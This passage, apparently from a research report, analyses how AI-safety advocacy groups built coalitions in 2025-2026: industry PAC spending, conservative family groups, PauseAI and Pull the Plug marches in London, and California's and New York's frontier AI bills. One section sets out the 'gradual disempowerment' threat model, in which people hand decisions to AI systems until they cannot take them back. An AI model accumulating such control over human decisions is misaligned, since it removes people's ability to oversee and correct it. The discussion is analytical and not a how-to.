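Leading the Future's success rate makes it look more effective than it was, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. It beat Bores in June, although his supporters outspent it in that race by almost two to one. The riskier candidates it backed in November did badly. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost despite support from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a related fund. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047.

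Neither network did much to persuade voters in November. By late October the two had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS. The Intercept attributed this retreat to the unpopularity of data centres and of AI itself. Democrats, however, campaigned on the subject. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who used voters' unease about data centres.

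Democrats won so widely that it is hard to say how much AI contributed. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But HR NEWS notes that before the election voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote. As with the polls on extinction, one result comes from rating an issue and the other from ranking it against others. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres.

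The money explains why safety groups wanted allies, but not why they added particular harms to their agendas. It also does not easily explain why the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, which came out two months after Leading the Future launched, was so narrow.

### Groups that organised on their own

Some potential allies saw AI as a problem without prompting from safety groups. In November 2025 Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, complained to Weigel that on AI, the White House was ignoring parents, religious Americans and workers. His institute soon joined the new Alliance for a Better Future, which was operating by the end of March 2026.

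The Alliance grew out of campaigns about children's safety online. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, chairs its policy council, which also includes the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. It introduced itself with a video of parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, told Fox News that the group thinks AI can be good for children if companies develop it well. The Alliance expected to spend at least $10 million in its first year, on advertising and public education in Washington and the states.

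Kelly's members had spent years fighting social media companies over children, and chatbots gave them a new product to object to, whether or not they believed in superintelligence. Such allies give a safety group access to churches, parents and Republican legislators, many of whom might ignore a warning about extinction. Adding child protection to a shared text is a small concession in return. The Heritage Foundation also sent two people to the New Orleans meeting, so the Future of Life Institute was drafting its principles partly with people who already had their own campaign.

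Fox News doesn't name the Alliance's donors. The Alliance's members and their concerns clearly came from outside the AI safety world, but some of its money may have come from inside it.

Having potential allies can't be enough to make a group widen its agenda, because other allies were available earlier. In 2023, critics of the pause letter wanted artists, gig workers and people who face automated border controls to have a say. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that named no AI risk except extinction. Unlike those critics, the conservative family groups had some influence with the party in power in 2025, and they hadn't begun by calling the safety groups' main fear imaginary.

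### A different idea of how people lose control

Some safety advocates now see job loss and concentrated power as connected to catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls loss of control a natural extension of both and links the three through "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover.

The reasoning starts with governments' and companies' need for ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Because they are needed, people can strike, vote with some effect or refuse an order. If AI systems do most of the work, strikes no longer threaten anyone, and the systems' owners become richer and harder to resist. A company that waits for human approval will also be slower than a competitor that lets its AI decide, so people hand over more and more decisions. Eventually they may be unable to take those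 decisions back, even if no AI ever rebels.

Someone who accepts this argument can support rules on monopolies or workers' bargaining rights as a way to prevent a catastrophe. In Sabatier's terms, they have changed a belief about what causes the problem. Such beliefs belong to the policy core and should change only rarely. Public opinion may make the change easier. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own.

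This belief can be hard to distinguish from a tactic. Alex McCoy, who runs the left-wing side of Humans First, told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres address the "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is a small group of investors and executives with too much power and no constraints, and that existential-risk campaigners are describing the same danger. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, wants equally broad alliances, but his main concern is existential risk. He told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". If extinction became a popular cause, Sherman would have less reason to campaign about data centres, while McCoy's reasons would be unchanged.

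The argument about disempowerment covers only some of the harms that coalitions have added. It gives no obvious reason to teach crisis counsellors about chatbots, as the Future of Life Institute agreed to do in Florida. The institute's interest in sharing wealth is also older than the current debate, since the Asilomar principles of 2017 already included shared prosperity.

### What donors pay for

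For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some of the money now goes to video creators. By April 2026, the Future of Life Institute had paid for 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

Working with content creators can widen a coalition's message because creators bring their own audiences and subjects. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for content creators, required 60 per cent of its fellows' output to be about AI's impact on society, which included workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks about AI on TikTok mainly in connection with jobs. A donor who wants to reach her viewers has to accept that focus or try to change the subject that attracts them.

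But ControlAI also pays creators to reach a larger audience, and it still asks for a ban on superintelligence. The videos on its own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Funding seems to give groups the means to widen their agendas, and a reason to if donors ask for it, but there is little evidence that donors have asked.

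### Encode widened in the other direction

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, as a teenager in California in 2020. She opposed Proposition 25, a ballot measure to replace cash bail with risk assessments, because she feared that biased algorithms would help decide who stayed in jail. Voters rejected the measure. By 2024 Encode was sponsoring SB 1047, a bill that would have addressed catastrophic risk from the largest AI models.

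Encode started with a harm that already had victims, then took up the one that does worst in message tests, which is the opposite of what public priorities would predict. Encode wasn't responding to Leading the Future's money either, because Leading the Future didn't exist yet.

A change of belief is a better explanation for Encode's wider agenda. A risk assessment used by a court and a very large language model can both harm people because nobody outside the organisation that built them has checked them properly. Someone who has campaigned for audits of the first doesn't need to change much to demand audits of the second. Donors had long been generous to work on existential risk, so money could also have influenced Encode, but that possibility isn't evidence that it did.

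### Which causes came first

The Declaration came out in March 2026, almost seven months before Quinnipiac's poll on human survival and eight months before the midterms, so neither could have caused it. The poll and the midterms may still give coalitions a reason to keep their agendas broad. Public interest in extinction had been low for too long to explain a change in 2025, but the message tests that appeared that November may have influenced how groups talked about their new concerns.

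The dates better support the industry's money and the conservative family groups as causes. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November the family groups were publicly criticising the White House over AI, and in January the Future of Life Institute brought its allies together in New Orleans. The Alliance for a Better Future probably appeared too late to influence the Declaration, but several of its members were active earlier. Most likely, the money made finding allies more urgent and the family groups made it easier. The narrow statement of October 2025 is less of a problem for this explanation if the institute was already talking to those allies. It probably was, because Tegmark spent months on private conversations before the Declaration.

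That account covers the American coalitions of 2025 and 2026, but it can't explain why Encode changed its remit at least a year earlier. A change of belief is still the best explanation for Encode's shift.

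## How do groups work with others and keep a single demand?

A group that needs allies doesn't have to take up their causes, although the Future of Life Institute did so with child protection. PauseAI US lets people join for any reason as long as they want a pause. PauseAI UK shared a march with a group that had different concerns and a different demand. ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now talk almost entirely about superintelligence and leave most other harms to other organisations.

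### One demand, any reason

Some members of PauseAI US fear extinction, according to its director, Holly Elmore. Others are artists angry about copyright, actors who want to control their digital likenesses, climate activists, or diplomats who worry about inequality between rich and poor countries. Elmore herself mainly fears existential risk, and she thinks most leaders of the PauseAI groups do too.

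She argues that nobody knows what a much more powerful model would do, so it is sensible to stop before building one, whichever outcome a person fears most. A rule on hiring software deals with one kind of harm, while a pause also covers dangers that nobody has predicted. She considers the feud between AI ethicists and safety advocates silly because more powerful models would make both sides' problems worse.

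However, a pause would help some members much more than others. In an online debate about PauseAI, one critic argued that halting ever-larger language models would do almost nothing about worries other than existential risk, and that restricting image generators would do nothing about existential risk. If a company has already trained an image generator on an illustrator's pictures, that generator would stay on sale during a pause. The illustrator would gain only if the pause also stopped the company from building a better one. A translator who still has work has more to gain, because the model that would replace her may not exist yet. Elmore's argument is therefore stronger for harms that grow with the models' abilities than for harms that today's models already cause.

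Another participant in the debate thought the same demand, a pause, could help safety advocates find allies. Safety researchers often prefer measures that would interest hardly anybody else, such as registries of AI chips or tests for dangerous capabilities. If people worried about extinction can't win alone, a pause may be one of the few things they can ask for together with artists and climate activists.

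The other objection, and a serious one, is that members with other worries will dilute the message. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, which belongs to the international network rather than to PauseAI US, estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. He thinks PauseAI could turn into a general anti-AI group. To prevent this, his chapter tries to keep its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When someone brings up data centres, its representatives stick to the facts and then return to extinction. Anyone can join, but members don't have much say over what the chapter tells a minister.

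A group has less control over what is said at a protest than in a meeting with a minister. At a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI's offices in March 2024, one observer thought the best speaker by far was a woman who condemned what AI companies were doing to Palestinians.

The network also has some formal protection. Its chapters must follow a common mission and shared guidance on messaging, and the central body can withdraw a chapter's right to use the brand. PauseAI UK's organisers also value having the demand in the name, because that makes it awkward to weaken. But the word "pause" can apply to other things. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a different group marched in London to call for a pause in data-centre expansion. A PauseAI chapter could shift its demand that far without changing its name.

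### The London march of 28 February 2026

The march brought PauseAI UK together with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigned mainly on present harms. Harry Atkinson, who had edited stories for films, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. They want citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, with decisions that bind the government. In these assemblies, a small group chosen to resemble the population hears from experts and then agrees on what to do. Lurken told Transformer that people worried about extinction and those worried about immediate harms both had good points, and that neither concern had to come at the expense of the other.

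PauseAI UK's organisers wanted the alliance but deliberately kept the two brands apart. On its own sign-up page, PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a "pause in principle", meaning they would agree to pause if every competitor paused at the same time and independent auditors monitored them all. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one, so PauseAI concentrated on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other marchers registered through Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines* (2026), which blames a few technology companies for stripping people's lives of creativity, security and connection.

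The two demands are compatible, but neither implies the other. A citizens' assembly could hear the evidence on superintelligence and vote against a pause.

The marchers gathered at OpenAI's London office and walked past Meta, DeepMind and Google, all near King's Cross. Transformer reported an estimate of 300 people at the peak. PauseAI's press release (2026) said "more than 300", and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. But Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking Spectator column that seems to describe the same event, counted 100 activists at the opening rally, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". The most likely number is about 300, compared with a few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

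### What the speakers and marchers talked about

Outside DeepMind, Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they had come with different concerns but had all concluded that AI development should slow down. His colleague Irina Tavera spoke about autonomous weapons and compared AI with the early days of nuclear weapons, when countries also needed to cooperate. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. At Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time.

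The marchers' own worries were at least as varied. Many of those who spoke to Transformer mentioned data centres and water. One picture-book author or illustrator had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but still named extinction as his main concern.

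Afterwards people sat in small groups in a Bloomsbury church to discuss what worried them and what should be done about it. The organisers modelled this on a citizens' assembly, although protesters can't represent the population. Each table reported to the room, and someone summarised the reports. At one table, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. Extinction came first in both that table's summary and the final one, but each time as one item in a long list. Another table agreed that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

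### Did the joint march work?

PauseAI UK's organisers judged the march a great success and said that the two groups had turned out in equal numbers. One attendee was much less happy. They had never been to a protest before, and they expected superintelligence to kill everyone but were otherwise optimistic about AI. Most of the speeches struck them as generic left-wing complaints about big technology companies. One speaker attacked monopolies, and another objected to nuclear-powered data centres. The speeches mentioned extinction a few times, but the other subjects overshadowed it. The attendee thought that groups with deep disagreements should be able to work together, but didn't feel that Pull the Plug's side was cooperating. The attendee might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not to one organised jointly with a group they disliked.

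This is a drawback because people who already care about extinction are the most likely to volunteer for PauseAI. A full-time PauseAI volunteer thought the account was about right but disagreed with its conclusion, replying that the march was for the public, journalists and politicians, and that it had brought in more people without weakening the message much. Another person who had been there came away trusting PauseAI UK's leaders more. A third had tried to start chants about extinction and felt that only the one that caught on made attending worthwhile, which somewhat supports the original complaint.

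In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a marcher from the other side made the opposite complaint, objecting to too much "doomer" rhetoric, too much hype about how transformative AI would be, and the equal billing for PauseAI. People notice the speeches they dislike, so the two complaints mostly show that each group's supporters heard things they would not have chosen to march for. They don't establish that the balance was about right.

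It is unclear how many of the marchers came for each group. One participant guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, while Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said that PauseAI had received more sign-ups. When PauseAI UK later cited the march in an appeal for funds, a reader pointed out that an even split would mean only about 150 people had come out for a pause. Miller answered that 150 was too low because many had come for both groups. A politician looking at the crowd would also have struggled to tell which group people had come to support.

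PauseAI's leaders also believed the march had changed minds. They later wrote that people who joined out of concern for present harms came to support a pause during the closing discussion. One attendee denied this and remembered only tables listing their concerns. However, the Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote, "We were asking for a pause", so PauseAI's demand reached at least one person from another group.

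### How the press described it

The unhappy attendee said that marching might seem more worthwhile if journalists reported a protest about extinction, and less so if they reported one about billionaires.

The early coverage gave some grounds for worry. The day before the march, The Star's *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026) described it as one of the biggest events in a series of protests against data centres. *Campaigners unite to stop dirty data centres*, by Global Action Plan, the environmental charity that coordinated the series, lists Pull the Plug among the supporters but not PauseAI. Readers of The Star's preview would therefore have linked PauseAI's march to a campaign it had not joined. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reported that the marchers wanted regulation of AI.

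PauseAI's message did better in later coverage. In November News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) described the February march as a demand that AI companies' leaders publicly support a pause, as did Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Neither mentioned Pull the Plug's assemblies in that description, and both used almost the same words as PauseAI's press release. Reporters who weren't there needed a sentence about what the protesters wanted, and PauseAI had written one. Having a separate demand probably helped PauseAI's message more than anything its speakers said that day.

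### Numbers or understanding?

Before the march, another commentator had objected to the whole approach, arguing that the policies that would substantially reduce the risk of extinction are radical. They might include forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the chips used to train AI, or negotiating an international pause with China. The commentator argued that politicians won't consider such policies unless they and the people they answer to understand what the companies are trying to build. On this view, a coalition adds supporters when campaigners need wider understanding, and talk about other harms uses up the audience's attention. The commentator would have viewed a coalition differently if a good policy were already politically feasible and only needed more votes.

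PauseAI's leaders think they need more supporters. At their conference in Brussels that February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Some politicians clearly accept the argument but don't act on it. Bricmont is only one example, from a friendly event, and there must be many others who don't yet understand the issue.

The two positions conflict more over the details of a treaty than over a pause in principle. Someone who fears for her job can sincerely tell a company to slow down. But when governments negotiate which chips to count and who may inspect them, supporters who never believed superintelligence was dangerous will have little reason to insist on strict terms. They might also be satisfied with a smaller concession, such as a ban on new data centres near their homes.

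### Marching separately

The two groups held separate marches in London that autumn. PauseAI UK's march on 21 November drew about 1,000 people according to ETV Bharat, though A News reported hundreds. Placards read "Just don't build AGI" and "AI is an extinction threat", and all the protesters Yeni Şafak quoted talked about superintelligence.

Pull the Plug marched on 5 December under the same name it had used in February, March Against the Machines. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reports that the march had more than 30 partner organisations, including Amnesty International UK and Extinction Rebellion. The organisers blamed AI for environmental damage, copyright violations, lost jobs and disinformation. News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that local campaigns against data centres also joined.

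None of these reports explains why the groups marched apart, but differences over tactics may have contributed. By October, Pull the Plug's members were interrupting industry events. In Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report, Fournes calls this kind of direct action "extremely counterproductive". PauseAI had promised that the February march would be legal and had arranged it with the police, so it would have found it harder to appear alongside Pull the Plug after the interruptions.

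PauseAI may also have needed a partner less. Its volunteer sign-ups rose to 681 in one week after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The news brought in some of the recruits that a joint march was supposed to attract. It also drew people to Pull the Plug, which began with other concerns. One of the members who disrupted a dinner in October, a 28-year-old bartender, had joined because of the catastrophic risks.

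### Groups that stay narrow

ControlAI has changed its subject twice. In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, it was campaigning in London about AI that surpasses humans. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from another advocacy group, cites a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Within a few months ControlAI had taken up deepfakes. It wanted laws that would apply to everyone involved in making or posting one, including the companies that develop the models. By October 2024 it had returned to its original subject, with a plan for governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Since then it has concentrated on briefing legislators about the danger of superintelligence.

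The campaign on deepfakes was only a partial departure, because making developers answer for their products is also a step towards controlling what they build. But it was still frame extension in Benford and Snow's sense. ControlAI is a rare example of a group that extended its frame and then narrowed it again. Narrowing it was probably easier because ControlAI relies on paid staff and didn't have a large membership that had joined over deepfakes. PauseAI Australia could not as easily drop a subject that half of its new members cared about.

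The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed its activities without adding to the harms it addresses. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would come ahead of research, because the institute thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It set out to persuade the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI models everywhere. Nate Soares, the institute's president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case to a general audience in a book published in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute decided not to invest in protests or grassroots organising, and left those to others.

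This is close to what the critic of the joint march wanted. A reader convinced by the book knows why the treaty would have to be strict. The drawback is that the institute can't offer sceptical readers an easier reason to agree, such as concern for jobs or children.

Both organisations still have allies. PauseAI UK generally defers to groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the text of a treaty, while PauseAI tries to organise the voters who would make politicians want one. In Germany, PauseAI and ControlAI work closely together and attended an event at the Bundestag, the German parliament, in 2026. Neither has to change its message because they already agree about the main danger, though either would find it harder to work with an actors' union.

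### What each arrangement needed

Open membership has worked for PauseAI while a few people decide what it tells politicians and nobody in power has yet tried to use concessions to win over the members who joined for other reasons. PauseAI also makes some smaller demands. In 2026 PauseAI UK began campaigning for a law on AI developers' liability, and proposed that Britain's AI Security Institute be notified of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. Its organisers say that such measures reduce the danger directly and can give PauseAI the influence it needs to ask for a pause. They would have to drop a measure that no longer did either, even if many members liked it.

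The joint march required much less agreement, since it lasted one day and either group could then leave. Separate demands and sign-up pages protected PauseAI's identity in its written materials, but what the crowd heard depended on who spoke and what they chose to say. One person at the march complained that a PauseAI representative gave a speech without mentioning existential risk. Better terms with Pull the Plug would not have fixed that, because the speaker was representing PauseAI.

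A narrow organisation can avoid most of these problems if donors fund its message and partners do the organising. Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at roughly ten times that of PauseAI, which had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries. In mid-2026 PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October, and a new donation was expected to add about two months.

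## How do bills change what a coalition asks for?

A bill has to specify details that a coalition can leave open in a march or a declaration, such as which companies are covered, how soon they must report an accident and what they pay if they don't. Legislators vote on a single text, and the bill's sponsors have to settle these questions before the session ends, often with people who want the bill to fail. PauseAI and Pull the Plug could march together behind two demands because nobody had to turn either into law. Similarly, Project Liberty Institute could endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration and leave its doubts about liability for later.

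### Two wish lists in one bill

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, combined two different sets of demands. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, wanted developers of the largest models to guard against mass-casualty attacks and loss of control. Economic Security California Action wanted to reduce a few companies' control of the AI market. In its press release for the launch, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), it led with CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers, start-ups and community groups, and also welcomed a requirement for fair and transparent pricing. Encode, the third sponsor, campaigned on behalf of young people who would live with the results.

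SB 1047 combined emergency shutdown requirements with CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters, attributes the combination to "some kind of deal" between the groups. CalCompute was only loosely connected to preventing catastrophe, although academics might use such a service for safety research. For the rest of the session, the safety groups were also asking for the computing cluster, as the economic-justice group was for emergency shutdowns.

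By June the bill was fairly strict. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and had to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A new Frontier Model Division would accredit auditors and collect safety reports. The bill also required developers and the owners of large computing clusters to publish a uniform price list, a provision included for Economic Security California Action.

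Wiener amended the bill on 15 August after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains the changes from the Fund's point of view. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its most important duties to an existing agency. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The attorney general could seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. People who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model had no duties under the bill.

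Economic Security California Action lost the price-list provision because start-ups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences, but it kept CalCompute. A few amendments made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and by penalizing auditors who knowingly misreported.

This fits Sabatier's theory quite well. The sponsors gave up an office, a legal phrase and some fines, but kept the principle that the state may stop a company from releasing a model that is too dangerous.

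The bill also won support from people with little interest in catastrophic risk. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint press release from the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists the Iron Workers, the National Organization for Women, Parents Together and more than 180 artists as supporters. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor in favour of the bill, though according to Astral Codex Ten its letter was mostly about copied voices and lost jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. None of these supporters had asked for a clause of their own, so the sponsors gained their backing without conceding anything.

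### A veto that called the bill too narrow

The legislature passed SB 1047 by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his veto message at length. Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could therefore give people a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

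Taken at face value, this is a complaint about the bill's remit. People who study biased lending and hiring have worried for years about high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data.

Astral Codex Ten doubts Newsom's explanation. The post claims that nobody actually opposed the bill for leaving out small models, and suggests, without direct evidence, that Newsom was doing a favour to technology investors who had supported him. The claim about small models is wrong, at least going by stated objections. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told legislators that, as with SB 1047, they objected to rules that overlooked risky models from small developers, though they may not have wanted those developers regulated.

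Supporters disagreed about what to do next. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with people worried about existential risk, asked whether they should join a "popular front" for one large bill that would also cover disinformation and the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethicists. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, advised them to split it up and try for audits, whistleblower protections or transparency. He feared that an alliance with unions would turn AI safety into a general campaign against technology, and he pointed out that some of the actors who backed SB 1047 dismissed catastrophic risk.

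The next bill was much closer to Ball's advice than to Wiblin's. The unions supported it anyway.

### What SB 53 gave up

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Wiener wrote it, and Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, joined by the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was no longer a sponsor.

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a standard for how good the framework has to be, so a company could in principle comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, although reporters and rivals could read the plan.

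Even this modest bill shrank before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that Wiener had made to satisfy opponents:

- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The strictest duties now applied to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which leaves out many of the outside testers who would be well placed to notice a problem.
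- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers. The state's technology department will advise the legislature instead.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models that they use only internally. They send the state confidential summaries.

Removing the release ban and the audits is harder to reconcile with Sabatier's theory than the 2024 amendments are. The theory treats the state's authority over companies as a policy core question, and SB 53 gives the state far less authority than SB 1047 would have. But the sponsors may not have changed their beliefs. They could have regarded disclosure as a first step, or decided that a weak law was better than a second veto.

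The narrower text did bring in a new kind of supporter. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53 and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Anthropic also noted that it and several competitors already did most of what the law would require. The value of such a law is that a company can't quietly stop doing these things when competition gets tougher. About 50 organisations registered their support, among them the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Future of Life Institute. (The list is slightly padded, since Encode appears on it three times.)

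Economic Security California Action kept CalCompute, its main demand, through two bills and a veto. A few months after the veto, a leader of the Economic Security Project, a related organisation, argued in CalMatters (2025) that the idea deserved attention in its own right, so it might have returned even without a safety bill. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates only a consortium to design the computing cluster. The consortium dissolves once it has delivered its report, due by January 2027, and none of this happens unless the legislature provides money.

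### New York starts from California's compromise

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was closer to SB 1047. It required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, as City & State New York (2025) reported, and legislators won back only a few stricter terms. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

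The table compares the bills using the two Assembly analyses, the text of SB 53, and law firm Cooley's guide to the changes, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Over 10²⁶ operations |
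| Developers with the strictest duties | All developers of covered models | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
| Harm that counts | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
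| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, with looser rules for contractors | Employees who work on safety | Employees and contractors | No special protection |
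| Public computing | CalCompute | A plan for CalCompute, if funded | None created | None created |

The fines changed most. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's training cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million and $30 million, the same as New York's original figures. For a $1 billion model, the first fine could have reached $100 million. Under SB 53, the maximum fine for one violation is no more than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

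New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. It sets a shorter deadline and requires large developers to register with a new state office that can write further rules. But amendments removed the original act's protection for workers at AI companies, as well as the release ban that had made it more than a disclosure law. The ban was removed before Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the Assembly, lost his congressional primary in June after the industry's campaign against him.

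Concessions in one state can therefore weaken a coalition's position in the next. Wiener dropped audits to get a bill through the California legislature, and Hochul could then offer New York legislators the resulting law as a respectable model without audits. The effect isn't permanent. In 2026, Illinois passed a bill centred on third-party audits, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

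### A detailed bill without a coalition

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, published a complete model bill for Congress called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set up a federal agency for advanced AI and required developers to obtain permits for the most dangerous systems. The group lacked partners like those behind SB 1047, which had members to mobilise and clauses of their own to defend. Other safety organisations knew about one another's work, but they had different funders, principles and favourite policies, and did not unite behind one text. Congress never voted on the bill. The Center for AI Policy ran short of money and closed in 2025, though it is still listed as a supporter of SB 53.

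A single case can't prove that the demand for permits failed because it lacked a coalition. Permits were a far more drastic demand than anything in SB 53, and SB 1047 failed even with a large coalition. But after the veto, the partners behind SB 1047 still had a legislator, several unions and a reason to try again, and they got SB 53 enacted a year later.

### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a clause in a large budget bill, and the clause would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. It would have preempted state rules and offered hardly anything in return, since Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them.

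The opposition was unusually broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* mentions legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Many state officials presumably disliked losing power to Washington, whatever they thought of AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, worried about the effect on state laws protecting children's safety and privacy, and on her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

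Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, tried to meet those concerns by agreeing with Blackburn to shorten the moratorium to five years and add language to protect children and the ELVIS Act, as PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports. The deal would have given some opponents what they wanted but left laws that others supported unprotected. New York's RAISE Act, for example, which the legislature had passed a few weeks earlier, was not about child safety or artists.

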